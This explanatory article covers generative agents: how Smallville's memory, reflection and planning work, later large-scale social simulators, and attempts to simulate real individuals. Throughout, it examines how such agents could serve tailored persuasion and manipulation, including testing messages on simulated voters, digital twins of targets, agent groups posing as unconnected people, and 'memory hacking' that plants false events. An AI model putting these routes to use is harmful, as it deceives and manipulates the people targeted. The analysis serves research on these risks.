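# Generative agents that simulate human daily life, and their use for tailored persuasion

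## What generative agents are and why their inventors warned about persuasion

A generative agent is a computer program that uses a language model, a memory and a planning routine to behave like a person over days, whereas an ordinary chatbot only has to carry on a conversation. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), researchers at Stanford University and Google, introduced the term in *Generative Agents* and tried the idea out on 25 characters in Smallville, a video-game town with houses, a café, a pharmacy and a college. They wrote one paragraph about each character's job, family and acquaintances, but did not script what the characters would do next. One morning John Lin, who runs the pharmacy counter, gets up, brushes his teeth, has breakfast and asks his son Eddy what he is working on. Eddy says he is finishing a piece of music for a class. When John's wife Mei gets up and asks about Eddy,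 John tells her about the music, and by nine he has opened the counter.

News travels through the town the same way. The researchers planted two facts with one agent each: Isabella Rodriguez meant to hold a Valentine's Day party, and Sam Moore was running for mayor. Two game days later they questioned all 25 agents. Thirteen knew about the party and eight about Sam's candidacy (both counts include the agent who started the news), and the researchers traced every yes to the conversation where the agent had heard the news. Of the twelve who had heard about the party from Isabella or another agent, five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never put it in their plans. The researchers did not measure whether Sam won anyone over.

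This section uses verbs like "asks" and "knows" for convenience. Park and colleagues compare their agents to animated Disney characters, which look alive but aren't, and say they don't mean to suggest that the agents have real agency.

### A language model playing a part

A language model is a program that estimates which token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) is likely to come next in a text. It computes a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ are the tokens so far. Developers set the model's billions of internal numbers by training it on an enormous body of human writing. To write a sentence, the software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

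To make such a model play a person, a user puts a description of that person at the start of the text. If the text begins with a kindly pharmacist who likes to discuss local politics, the most likely continuation is something such a pharmacist might say, because the model was trained on novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare the result to an improvising actor, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the chatbot generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never settled on one. A character that a model plays is likewise fixed only as far as the text in front of the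 model fixes it. A generative agent's stored memories and plans are meant to correct this weakness.

Game studios had lifelike characters long before this, mostly controlled by rules. An author lists the situations a character may meet and the response to each, using structures such as finite-state machines and behaviour trees. These rules fail when something happens that nobody listed. Park and colleagues estimate that a conventional game would need hand-written scripts for tens of characters to stage Isabella's party, whereas in Smallville it was enough to tell Isabella. A user can also type in that her stove is burning, and she will turn it off and make breakfast again.

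Social scientists have long simulated people with agent-based models. In Thomas Schelling's classic 1971 model, dots on a grid represent households. According to Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), communities in the model end up segregated even when each household has only a slight preference for neighbours of its own race. The dots have no personality, but anyone can read the rule they follow and see why the neighbourhoods separated.

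Language models reverse that trade-off. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, note that critics had long complained that the people in rule-based models were too simple and that the results had too little connection to data. Agents that remember and argue partly address the complaint about simplicity. Larooij and Törnberg expect the connection to data to get worse, since nobody can trace why a model with billions of parameters produced a given reply, the same input can yield different replies, and the models tend to exaggerate group stereotypes. Meanwhile, the number of agents is no longer much of an obstacle. Simulating two days in Smallville took several days of computing and thousands of dollars. *ABSClaw* (2026), a recent paper on social simulation, cites a system called Light Society that exceeds one billion agents by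 mixing full language models with smaller models distilled from them.

### Lifelike, right on average, right about one person

People who build simulated humans may want them to seem real, to predict how a population will respond, or to predict what a particular person will do. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Smallville tested whether agents were believable. Park and colleagues had 100 people watch a replay of an agent's life and then rank five sets of answers to interview questions, such as what the agent would do if its breakfast were burning, by how believable they were. One set came from the full agent, three from versions with parts of the memory switched off, and one from a human crowdworker answering in character. The full agent ranked highest. The crowdworkers beat only the most stripped-down version, and that difference was not statistically significant.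 The researchers did not intend the crowdworkers to represent the best that people can do. The answers could not be judged for accuracy, because an agent such as John Lin is fictional and there is no fact about what he would really have said.

Believable agents can also be poor models of how people behave. Other agents suggested many unsuitable ideas for Isabella's party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely said no. She eventually said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect the cause is instruction tuning, the extra training that makes commercial chatbots helpful and polite. This is a problem for studying persuasion, since most people are presumably harder to persuade than Isabella.

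Believability was nonetheless the main form of validation in 22 of the 35 studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review, by the count in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026). The paper also warns that researchers often show that a single agent is convincing and treat this as validation of the whole simulation. Diamond and Banerjee (2024) object more bluntly in *On the Ethical Considerations of Generative Agents* that results from generative agents describe the software and its underlying model, and have no causal tie to how humans behave. That seems right as a default, but researchers could still check the results against real people and find that they match. Methods for such checks are still immature, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

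Some simulations have done well when researchers compared them with real populations. These comparisons usually test predictions of a treatment effect, the average difference that a message or other intervention makes compared with a control group. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the language model GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real average effects, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They were poor for differences between demographic groups and for field experiments, which take place outside the survey setting.

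Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, but not when predicting one person's answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected answers from 1,052 US adults to 150 questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing would get 35% of the answers right. Always picking the most common answer, which ignores differences between people, gets 59.3%. Simulations given only a participant's demographic details scored 60.4%, so those details helped very little in telling individuals apart. The participants themselves matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. An accuracy of 70% is therefore about halfway between always picking the most common answer and predicting people as well as their own earlier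 answers do.

The same study also shows that a method can be accurate without being believable as a person. Decision trees, a statistical method with no persona or conversation, reached 72.6% accuracy after training on other participants' answers, almost the same as the best simulation the team built by prompting alone.

### Persuasion, tailoring and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its goal, offers facts and reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation gets around the person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. It includes deception, which is deliberately planting a false belief. Coercion, which takes options away, and nudging, which rearranges how options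 appear, are not manipulation.

Tailored persuasion is persuasion whose content or manner fits what the persuader knows about the individual. It can be honest or dishonest. El-Sayed and colleagues use the example of a fitness coach in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), the source of the framework that Akbulut and colleagues adopt. Suppose the coach knows that a client's father had a heart attack at fifty. Explaining what exercise does for the heart, with the evidence, would be tailored and rational persuasion. If the coach also knows that the client is lonely and ashamed of gaining weight, falsely saying that people at the gym have been laughing would be tailored and manipulative. The coach has the same goal in both cases, and the client may end up equally fit. Akbulut and colleagues would still count the lie as a process harm, meaning a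 harm in how the influence works. An outcome harm occurs only if the person changes course and is worse off for it. Manipulation can also be untailored, as when a billboard shows every passerby the same faked before-and-after photograph.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that real conversations mix the two, and experts disagree about where the line falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, gives a common definition of manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The choice of definition matters especially for simulated people. A sender could pick a message in which every sentence is true because a simulation of the recipient responded to it. If manipulation depends on awareness, the recipient's not knowing about the simulation might be enough to make the message manipulative.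 If it depends on bypassing reasoning, the message might not be manipulative, although Akbulut and colleagues also list transparency among the things that manipulation subverts.

### The warning of 2023

Park and colleagues set out the dangers of their invention in section 8.3, near the end of the Smallville paper. They name four risks:

- People may form one-sided emotional attachments to agents, known as parasocial relationships, and come to rely on them too much.
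- An application may act on an agent's wrong inference about what a user wants, with results that run from annoyance to outright harm.
- Agents may worsen dangers that generative AI already poses: deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, audio or video), misinformation and tailored persuasion.
- Designers and developers may consult agents in place of the people they are designing for.

Persuasion takes up two words of that list. The authors write only that agents "may exacerbate existing risks associated with generative AI", then turn to remedies, chiefly an audit log of what users put in and what the agents produce. They do not explain who would be persuading whom, or what memory and planning would add to a text that a plain chatbot could write, and they report no experiment on persuasion. These omissions are understandable in a paper about game characters, but they leave the warning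 without a mechanism that anyone could test.

The other items arguably explain part of the mechanism, and attachment is one candidate. Shanahan and colleagues observe that a user who credits a chatbot with feelings is open to emotional manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that an AI system's output tends to be more persuasive when people have spent longer with the system and interacted with it more personally. The worry about designers also applies, because a campaign that tests its slogans on simulated voters instead of real ones is making the substitution that Park and colleagues advise against.

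Later warnings were slightly more specific. Joon Sung Park told Stanford HAI in 2023 that the real risk was less that disinformation would increase than that it would spread faster, because it would seem to come from a trusted, humanlike source. Diamond and Banerjee argue that memory and reflection could make scams and impersonation more realistic and harder to detect. Anthis and colleagues mention political messages that appear to come from real people. These arguments rest on plausibility rather than measurements, and in all of them the agent delivers the message. A persuader can also use an agent as a listener, practising on it before approaching a real person.

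### Routes from simulation to influence

The simplest use of a simulated listener is to test messages. A persuader tries several messages on a simulated sample and sends real people the one that did best. This works if the simulation correctly ranks the messages by their average effect, even if it is wrong about nearly every individual and isn't lifelike.

A more ambitious persuader simulates the target, using a language model that has data about one real person and answers as that person would. Companies sell this idea as a "digital twin". The persuader tailors a message to the twin, then sends it to the real person. The twin must therefore be accurate about that individual, which means matching their survey answers and also reacting to a new argument as they would. Even a perfect twin would be of little use if messages tailored to one person were hardly more persuasive than a good message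 for everybody. The evidence on this is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some studies in which personalisation adds about 3 percentage points of persuasive effect, and others in which it adds little or nothing.

The remaining route is for agents to interact with the target directly. A single agent might hold a long conversation and remember what the person said last week. A group of agents might pose as unconnected people who share an opinion, to make the target think it is more common than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that real-world attempts to influence people with AI are well documented. It finds little systematic evidence that they are widespread or work better than human-made content, partly because distributing a message often costs more than producing it. An agent used this way has to be believable, which is the only quality the Smallville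 evaluators ranked, but it does not have to predict anyone's behavior or resemble an actual person.

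## How a generative agent remembers, reflects and plans

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. When it writes a line for John Lin, it works only from the text it receives at that moment. In a generative agent, ordinary computer code outside the model therefore keeps a record of John's week and supplies the relevant parts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls such code a harness. It puts together the prompt (the text that goes to the model), processes the answer and runs the loop again without a person steering it.

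All 25 characters in Smallville ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model ChatGPT used at the time. John and Isabella behave differently because the code stores different text about each of them and selects which parts to give the model.

### From perception to memory

At each time step in the game, the server sends every agent a list of the people and objects within a fixed visual range. The code writes what the agent perceives into the agent's memory stream as plain sentences, for instance that the refrigerator is empty or that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee. Park and colleagues call these entries observations. The code also records when each observation was created and last used.

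Each character's memory stream starts with the contents of their opening paragraph. The code splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each piece as a separate memory, so John starts with one memory that he loves his family and another that he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man.

The server holds a tree of places, in which the town contains houses, a house contains a kitchen and the kitchen contains a stove. Each agent has its own copy, covering only the places it has visited or knew at the start. The copy of a place can go out of date once the agent leaves, and the code corrects it only when the agent comes back.

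### Choosing what to recall

In 2023 the full stream did not fit into the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The researchers also expected that irrelevant entries would distract the model. Summarising the stream did not work as well as selecting relevant memories. When Isabella was asked what she was passionate about, with a summary of all her experiences to draw on, she talked about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. She talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party when the code picked out relevant memories instead.

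To pick them out, the code scores every memory on three qualities:

- Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the code last retrieved the memory. It falls by half a percent an hour and takes about 138 hours, or nearly six days, to halve.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the code creates the memory. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date.
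- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation or question. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the code computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|). Texts about the same thing score close to 1 and unrelated texts score lower.

These numbers are on different scales, so the code stretches each quality to run from 0 to 1 across the memories, using x′ = (x − min) / (max − min). Then it adds them up:

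score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. The highest-scoring memories that fit into the context window go into the prompt.

Suppose someone asks an agent about a party, and the agent has only three memories. It had breakfast an hour ago, heard about the party a day ago, and went through a break-up ten days ago.

| Memory | Hours since last use | Importance (1–10) | Similarity | Scaled recency | Scaled importance | Scaled relevance | Total |
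|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| News of the party | 24 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 2.42 |
| Break-up | 240 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.29 |

The unscaled recencies are 0.995, 0.887 and 0.300, so the party's scaled recency is (0.887 − 0.300) / (0.995 − 0.300) = 0.84. The news of the party scores well above the other memories, although it is neither the newest nor the most important. If the prompt has room for two memories, it also includes the ten-day-old break-up, even though the question is about a party.

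The scaling makes every score relative to the other memories. Without the break-up, the party would be the oldest memory and its recency score would drop from 0.84 to 0. The closest match also gets a full point for relevance, even when it is a poor match. Retrieving a memory resets its recency, so memories of a subject that comes up often keep a high recency score. Someone could presumably keep an idea prominent in an agent's memory by mentioning it often.

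### Reflection

Agents that have only observations to work from draw poor conclusions about the people around them. A user asked Klaus Mueller, a student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations, he chose Wolfgang because Wolfgang appeared most often in his memory, though the two only pass each other in their dormitory. Once his memory also held reflections, he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

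A reflection is a general conclusion that the code has the model draw from an agent's memories. The process starts when the importance ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150. Fifty-one events rated 3 would be enough, and so would sixteen rated 10. In Smallville this happened two or three times a day, and went as follows:

1. The code sends the model the agent's 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that they could answer. For Klaus, one question was what topic he is passionate about.
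2. It uses each question as a query and retrieves the memories that score highest, including earlier reflections.
3. It asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that support it.
4. It stores each insight as a new memory, with pointers to the supporting ones.

Reflections can cite earlier reflections, so they form trees. The bottom of Klaus's tree contains events such as reading about gentrification and talking to a librarian about his project. The middle contains statements about how he spends his time, and the top contains the conclusion that he is highly dedicated to his research.

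The pointers let a researcher trace a conclusion back to the events underneath it, but Park and colleagues describe no step that checks whether those events support it. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that reflection based only on the model's own knowledge, without outside feedback, risks contradicting the facts. Reflections may also matter less often than the trees suggest. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which compares several memory designs, reports that Park and colleagues' design retrieves mostly raw observations rather than reflections.

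### Plans, reactions and conversation

A model that picks the most plausible action at each moment will have Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch is plausible at each of those times. To prevent this, the code gives the model a summary of the character and of the previous day, and has it draft a plan for the coming day in five to eight parts.

John's son Eddy plans to work on his music composition from 1 to 5 p.m. The code has the model divide this block into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. The detailed plan includes a snack at 4:00, a short walk at 4:05 and tidying his workspace at 4:50. Plans are also stored in the memory stream, where they compete with observations and reflections for retrieval.

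At each time step, the code also prompts the model to decide whether the agent should continue its plan or react to something. In the researchers' example, John comes home early and at 4:56 p.m. sees Eddy walking in the garden. The code searches John's memory for information about his relationship with Eddy and what Eddy is doing. The model summarizes the results: Eddy is John's son, he has been working on a composition, and he likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music. Based on this summary, the model suggests that John ask about the composition, and the code redrafts the rest of John's plan.

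To start the conversation, the code prompts the model for what John would say, supplying the same summary and the intended reaction. Eddy perceives John's question as an event. The code retrieves Eddy's memories of his father, adds the dialogue so far and prompts the model for Eddy's reply. They alternate until one ends the conversation. Each agent keeps the dialogue in its memory, which is how news of the party could travel between agents.

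The code then has to translate actions back into the game. It finds the right place for Eddy's walk by having the model choose from a tree of places, one level at a time, from the family's house to the garden. A conventional path-finding algorithm moves the character there. When an action involves an object, another call to the model determines how the object changes. For example, making an espresso switches the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". One greeting between father and son therefore takes a series of calls, which helps explain why simulating 25 agents for two days was so expensive.

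### What each part contributes

Park and colleagues switched off parts of the memory in the believability test from the previous section, so the test also shows how much each part of the design contributes. The interviews had 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections, and each evaluator saw one question of each kind. The researchers converted the evaluators' rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system related to the Elo ratings used in chess.

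| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflection | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworker in character | 22.95 |
| Agent without memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

If the researchers kept TrueSkill's default settings, as an average rating close to 25 suggests, these figures imply that the full agent would beat the agent without any memory in about 93% of comparisons, and the agent that lacked only reflection in about 69%. Park and colleagues also describe the gap between the top and bottom ratings as eight standard deviations, which makes it sound larger than it is. Those standard deviations measure the uncertainty in each rating rather than how much the answers varied, and they shrink as more evaluators take part.

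Observations made the largest difference, at 4.4 points, compared with 3.0 for reflection and 1.2 for planning. The test may understate these effects, because all versions of an agent drew on memories that the full version had gathered over two days. An agent that had lived without plans from the start would have had stranger experiences to report. But the test may also overstate the effects, because the kinds of question closely match the parts of the design. For example, an agent with no access to its plans is bound to do badly when asked what it will be doing at 10 the next morning.

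Reflection helped with questions that call for a judgment about someone else. Maria was asked what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without reflections, she said she didn't know what he liked, although she had talked with him many times. With reflections, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition. A persuader would want the same ability, because a large part of tailoring a message is working out what a person cares about from scattered conversations.

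The researchers also tested whether agents got to know one another during the two-day run, as news of the party and of Sam's candidacy spread. They asked every agent about every other agent before and after the run, and counted a tie when two agents each knew of the other. Network density is the share of possible ties that exist, η = 2|E| / (|V|(|V| − 1)), where |V| is the number of agents and |E| is the number of ties. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, which is an increase from about 50 ties to 222 out of the 300 that twenty-five agents can form.

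A tie here means only that two agents are acquainted, but the agents were usually right about whom they knew. Of their 453 answers about other agents, six (1.3%) had no basis in memory.

### Weaknesses that matter for persuasion

Some of the agents' mistakes were harmless. They walked into shops after closing time, and entered an occupied dormitory bathroom because the model treated dormitory bathrooms as having room for several people. After learning about a bar, some started having lunch there. Other weaknesses affect whether an agent can stand in for a person someone is trying to persuade.

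Isabella took on an interest in literature from other agents' party suggestions. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made her too agreeable, but the memory design probably adds to the problem. Every polite acceptance becomes a memory. When someone later asks Isabella what she likes, the code retrieves those acceptances and the model treats them as evidence of her tastes, whereas a person who says yes to be nice usually still knows that was the reason.

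Users could influence an agent more strongly by typing an instruction as its "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat it as an order. John started out with a memory that Sam was a kind man, and he had discussed the election with his friends. But when his inner voice told him in one sentence that he was going to run against Sam, he decided to run and told his wife and son.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, measured an extreme form of this pliability, in which an agent drops its own role and takes on its partner's. They had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, and added a medical consultation for comparison. In one example, an agent that was supposed to book a room for a customer began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package itself. Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to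 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Models that reason at length before answering still echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made no difference.

The problem typically appeared after seven or more turns, and agents playing customers were more prone to it than those playing sellers. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use an agent as a simulated buyer or voter. The researchers searched for echoing only in the 93% of conversations that ended in a deal, so counting completed deals would not have revealed it.

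It is unclear whether better models will stop echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and found that instructions to stay in role reduced the rate without eliminating it. Requiring structured responses brought it down to 9%. They suspect that models echo because developers train them to talk with humans, who correct a conversation when it goes off course, rather than with other models. *SPASM* (2026) suggests that the cause is how the software builds the conversation history. In its experiments, echoing was substantial when the software simply joined past messages together, and disappeared when it built the history differently. If that result holds in negotiations, much of the failure comes from the software around the model and is fairly easy to fix. Even with that fix, agents could stay in role and still give in too easily.

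The agents' memory was unreliable in several ways. Sometimes the code failed to retrieve the right entry, as when Rajiv Patel said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom Moreno remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but wasn't sure there was a party.

At other times the model added details. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, apparently confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist. Park and colleagues found that agents rarely invented knowledge outright, but Larooij and Törnberg warn that an agent may "recall" events it never experienced.

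The sample conversations in the Smallville paper show why this matters for measuring opinion. In one, Tom tells Isabella that he dislikes Sam and finds him out of touch with the community. In another, John tells a user posing as a reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam because they like his platform. Perhaps Tom changed his mind, or John embellished, or the samples come from different runs. A researcher who interviewed only John would record three votes for Sam and might credit Sam's campaign with winning over Tom.

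Park and colleagues also feared what they call memory hacking, in which someone uses a carefully crafted conversation to convince an agent that something happened when it didn't. They did not test this, but nothing in the design seems likely to prevent it. The retrieval score depends on how recent, important and relevant a memory is, and doesn't account for whether it is true or came from a reliable source. A dramatic lie would probably get a high importance rating, so the agent would retrieve it more readily than a dull fact and reflect sooner. That reflection could turn the lie into a general belief, with the lie cited as evidence.

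When a persuader rehearses on simulated listeners, success may therefore show only that the agents were easy to persuade. An agent used as the persuader may tell its target false things even if no one instructed it to deceive.

### What later designs kept and changed

Context windows have grown since 2023, and some now hold one or two million tokens, so a model could probably read a Smallville agent's entire two-day history at once. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) gives several reasons for selecting memories anyway. Models tend to lose information in the middle of a long text, and rereading a whole history at every turn is slow and expensive. Facts also go out of date, so the system needs a way to handle old ones. Even good recall may not be enough, since systems with near-perfect scores on tests of conversational memory can fall to 40–60% when they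 have to use the same facts in a task.

Sources disagree about how much of the original scoring formula survives. Sheverev and colleagues write that most memories of this type still use it, and that nearly everything since has refined or replaced one of its components. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, calls the formula influential but says the most widely adopted baseline is plain similarity search, which ignores recency and importance. The survey also describes a newer method, MemRL, which filters memories by similarity and then ranks them by a learned estimate of how much each one contributes to success at the task. This would be an odd criterion for a simulated person, since people remember many things that are no use to them.

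The bigger change is in what happens to old memories. Smallville's stream only ever grows. If Tom first dislikes Sam and later comes round, both opinions stay in the stream, and he voices whichever one the code retrieves. Several systems that Sheverev and colleagues survey try to do better:

- Zep stores when each fact became true and when it stopped being true, so a question about where someone lived in February gets the right answer even after they have moved.
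- A-MEM links each new note to similar old ones and rewrites the descriptions of the old notes in the light of the new one.
- Memory-R1 trains a model to decide whether to add, update or delete an entry, or to do nothing. About 152 question-and-answer pairs were enough training to beat strong earlier systems.

Zep's approach looks the most useful for studying persuasion, because it preserves the date on which a belief changed. A system that rewrites or deletes entries may give more consistent answers, but a researcher could no longer see what the agent believed before somebody talked to it. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), research attention is also shifting from retrieving stored memories to generating new ones on demand. In the Smallville study, researchers confirmed each agent's claim to know about the party by finding the conversation in which it had heard the news.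 Such a check could become much harder with generated memories.

Other projects found that a simpler design was enough. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of agents that must cooperate to survive, puts a simple log of past actions into the prompt, citing earlier evidence that such logs are enough to produce rich social dynamics in simpler settings. *Sentipolis* (2026) instead adds to the design by giving agents emotions that change over time and attaching emotion to their memories. Its review of earlier work shows that in conversations over many sessions, models still recall less well than humans do and often attribute events to the wrong person.

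The purpose of these simulated worlds has also changed. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) keeps the town full of agents but puts less emphasis on whether they look credible. It aims to produce training data that people can audit and that makes the next version of a model better at handling social situations.

### From 25 agents to a billion

Larger simulations keep parts of the Smallville design and replace others with parts that need less computation. The simulator in *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), built at Tsinghua University, stays closest to the original. It ran more than 10,000 agents through 5 million interactions. Each agent has a memory stream in two linked parts, one for events and one for what the agent thought of them. Each agent also has needs, which drive its plans, and ratings from 0 to 10 for six emotions and for its attitude to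 particular topics.

The software uses the language model only when a formula isn't enough. It chooses a café, for example, with the gravity model from geography, in which the chance of going to a place rises with its attractiveness and falls with distance.

The attitude ratings make this simulator more convenient than Smallville for studying persuasion, because a researcher can see how much a message changed each agent's attitude. Piao and colleagues report that their results on polarisation, inflammatory messages and other topics align with real-world experiments. A match in the overall pattern does not show that a two-point shift in an agent's rating corresponds to any particular shift in a person's attitude.

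*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) imitates X and Reddit with up to one million agents. Each agent remembers the posts it has seen, its past actions and its reasons for them, but has no reflection module. Instead of a daily plan, it has 24 probabilities, one for being active in each hour of the day. When the software activates an agent, a recommendation algorithm selects posts for it, and the language model picks from 21 actions, such as liking, reposting or doing nothing.

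The simulation reproduced several trends from real social media, but its agents were more susceptible than humans to the herd effect, the tendency to like what others have already liked. This looks like Isabella's problem on a larger scale, and it would make a campaign that relies on fake popularity seem more effective than it is.

Agents can also sort themselves into groups without anyone planning it. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) reports that communities formed around a common language in an online society of 33,299 chatbots. Among the 17,746 that mostly used English, communities formed around similar content.

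Light Society, the billion-agent system mentioned in the previous section, simplifies its agents the most. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) used it to simulate how opinions spread through a network. Each agent has one of 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey and one of three opinions: agree, neutral or disagree. In each round, some well-connected "influencers" talk to their contacts, who may change their opinions.

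Using a language model for that many conversations would cost too much, so the researchers recorded a sample of its responses and trained a small neural network to predict them. The network replaces most of the calls to the language model. At this scale, the simulation is close to the older rule-based models, except that its rule comes from a language model's responses.

This shortcut can distort estimates of how often conversations change someone's mind, which is what a persuader cares about. Guan and colleagues compared five kinds of stand-in on the statement that AI will cause mass unemployment. All five predicted individual responses about equally well, but the share of conversations that changed someone's mind differed from that of the language model they were imitating by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points. These figures don't include any gap between the language model and real people.

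The opinions in these simulations also reflect what the underlying model learned in training. When half the influencers agreed that the Earth is flat and the other half were neutral, the population still moved towards disagreeing. Agents may give way on a matter of taste, such as a party programme, but resist a claim that contradicts what the model learned, whatever the character is supposed to believe. A simulated flat-earther might therefore be easier to talk out of the belief than a real one.

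Guan and colleagues also ran a smaller simulation that restored more of the Smallville design. For a week, 150 agents with a memory of recent conversations and a daily reflection talked freely about whether humans will build a city on Mars within 50 years. The diversity of their views, measured by how far apart their statements were in meaning, fell by 36%, though the reasons they gave became more varied within each camp. The researchers had no human comparison group, so they could not tell whether 150 people would have converged as much. They warn that a controllable simulator of opinion makes it easier, in principle, to design persuasive content and large information operations, and they recommend treating its results as hypotheses to check against real people.

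## Simulating real individuals from what they say about themselves

When the text in the prompt comes from a real person, researchers can ask the person and the simulation the same questions and count how often their answers agree. They can't do this with John Lin because he is fictional.

Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville project, took this step with the study of 1,052 US adults. He and his colleagues first posted it in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for the simulations. They have since changed the title and repeated the simulations with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the figures below come from these repeated simulations. Three of them have also founded a company that develops such simulations, but they did so after the data collection and first analyses.

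### Two hours of conversation in one prompt

A survey firm recruited the participants to match the US adult population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. The sample matched closely on race but not on party, with Democrats making up 35% against a target of 27%. In early summer 2024, each participant talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed the script of the American Voices Project, in which people tell the story of their lives and answer questions on private subjects such as arrests in the family. Speech-recognition software transcribed each answer, and GPT-4o then either generated a follow-up question or moved on. The transcripts average 6,491 words.

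Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the software puts that person's data into a prompt, tells the model to imitate the person and adds up to four survey questions. A whole transcript fits into the context window, so the software does not need to select relevant memories, as Smallville's code had to. The simulated people answer questionnaires but do not live through days, so they are not generative agents.

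The team tried to remove overlaps between the prompt and the test questions, because a model can copy an answer that is already in its prompt. When the prompt contained a participant's survey answers, the software left out the answers to the questions being tested. For personality questions, it left out every answer about the same trait. The team also screened all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question, first with a language model and then by hand, and dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions as near-duplicates, leaving 150.

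### Why the yardstick matters

A simulation scored a point on a survey question only if its answer matched the participant's. The last two columns of this table show the same accuracy in two other ways.

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
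| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

People are not perfectly consistent, so it seems fair to divide a simulation's accuracy by the 79.5% that participants managed themselves. The best simulation then scores 92%, which sounds as if the model had nearly captured the person. But a program that gives everybody the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale, and it knows nothing about anyone. The last column starts the scale at that program instead:

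share of the gap closed = (accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

On this measure the best simulation gets about two-thirds of the way.

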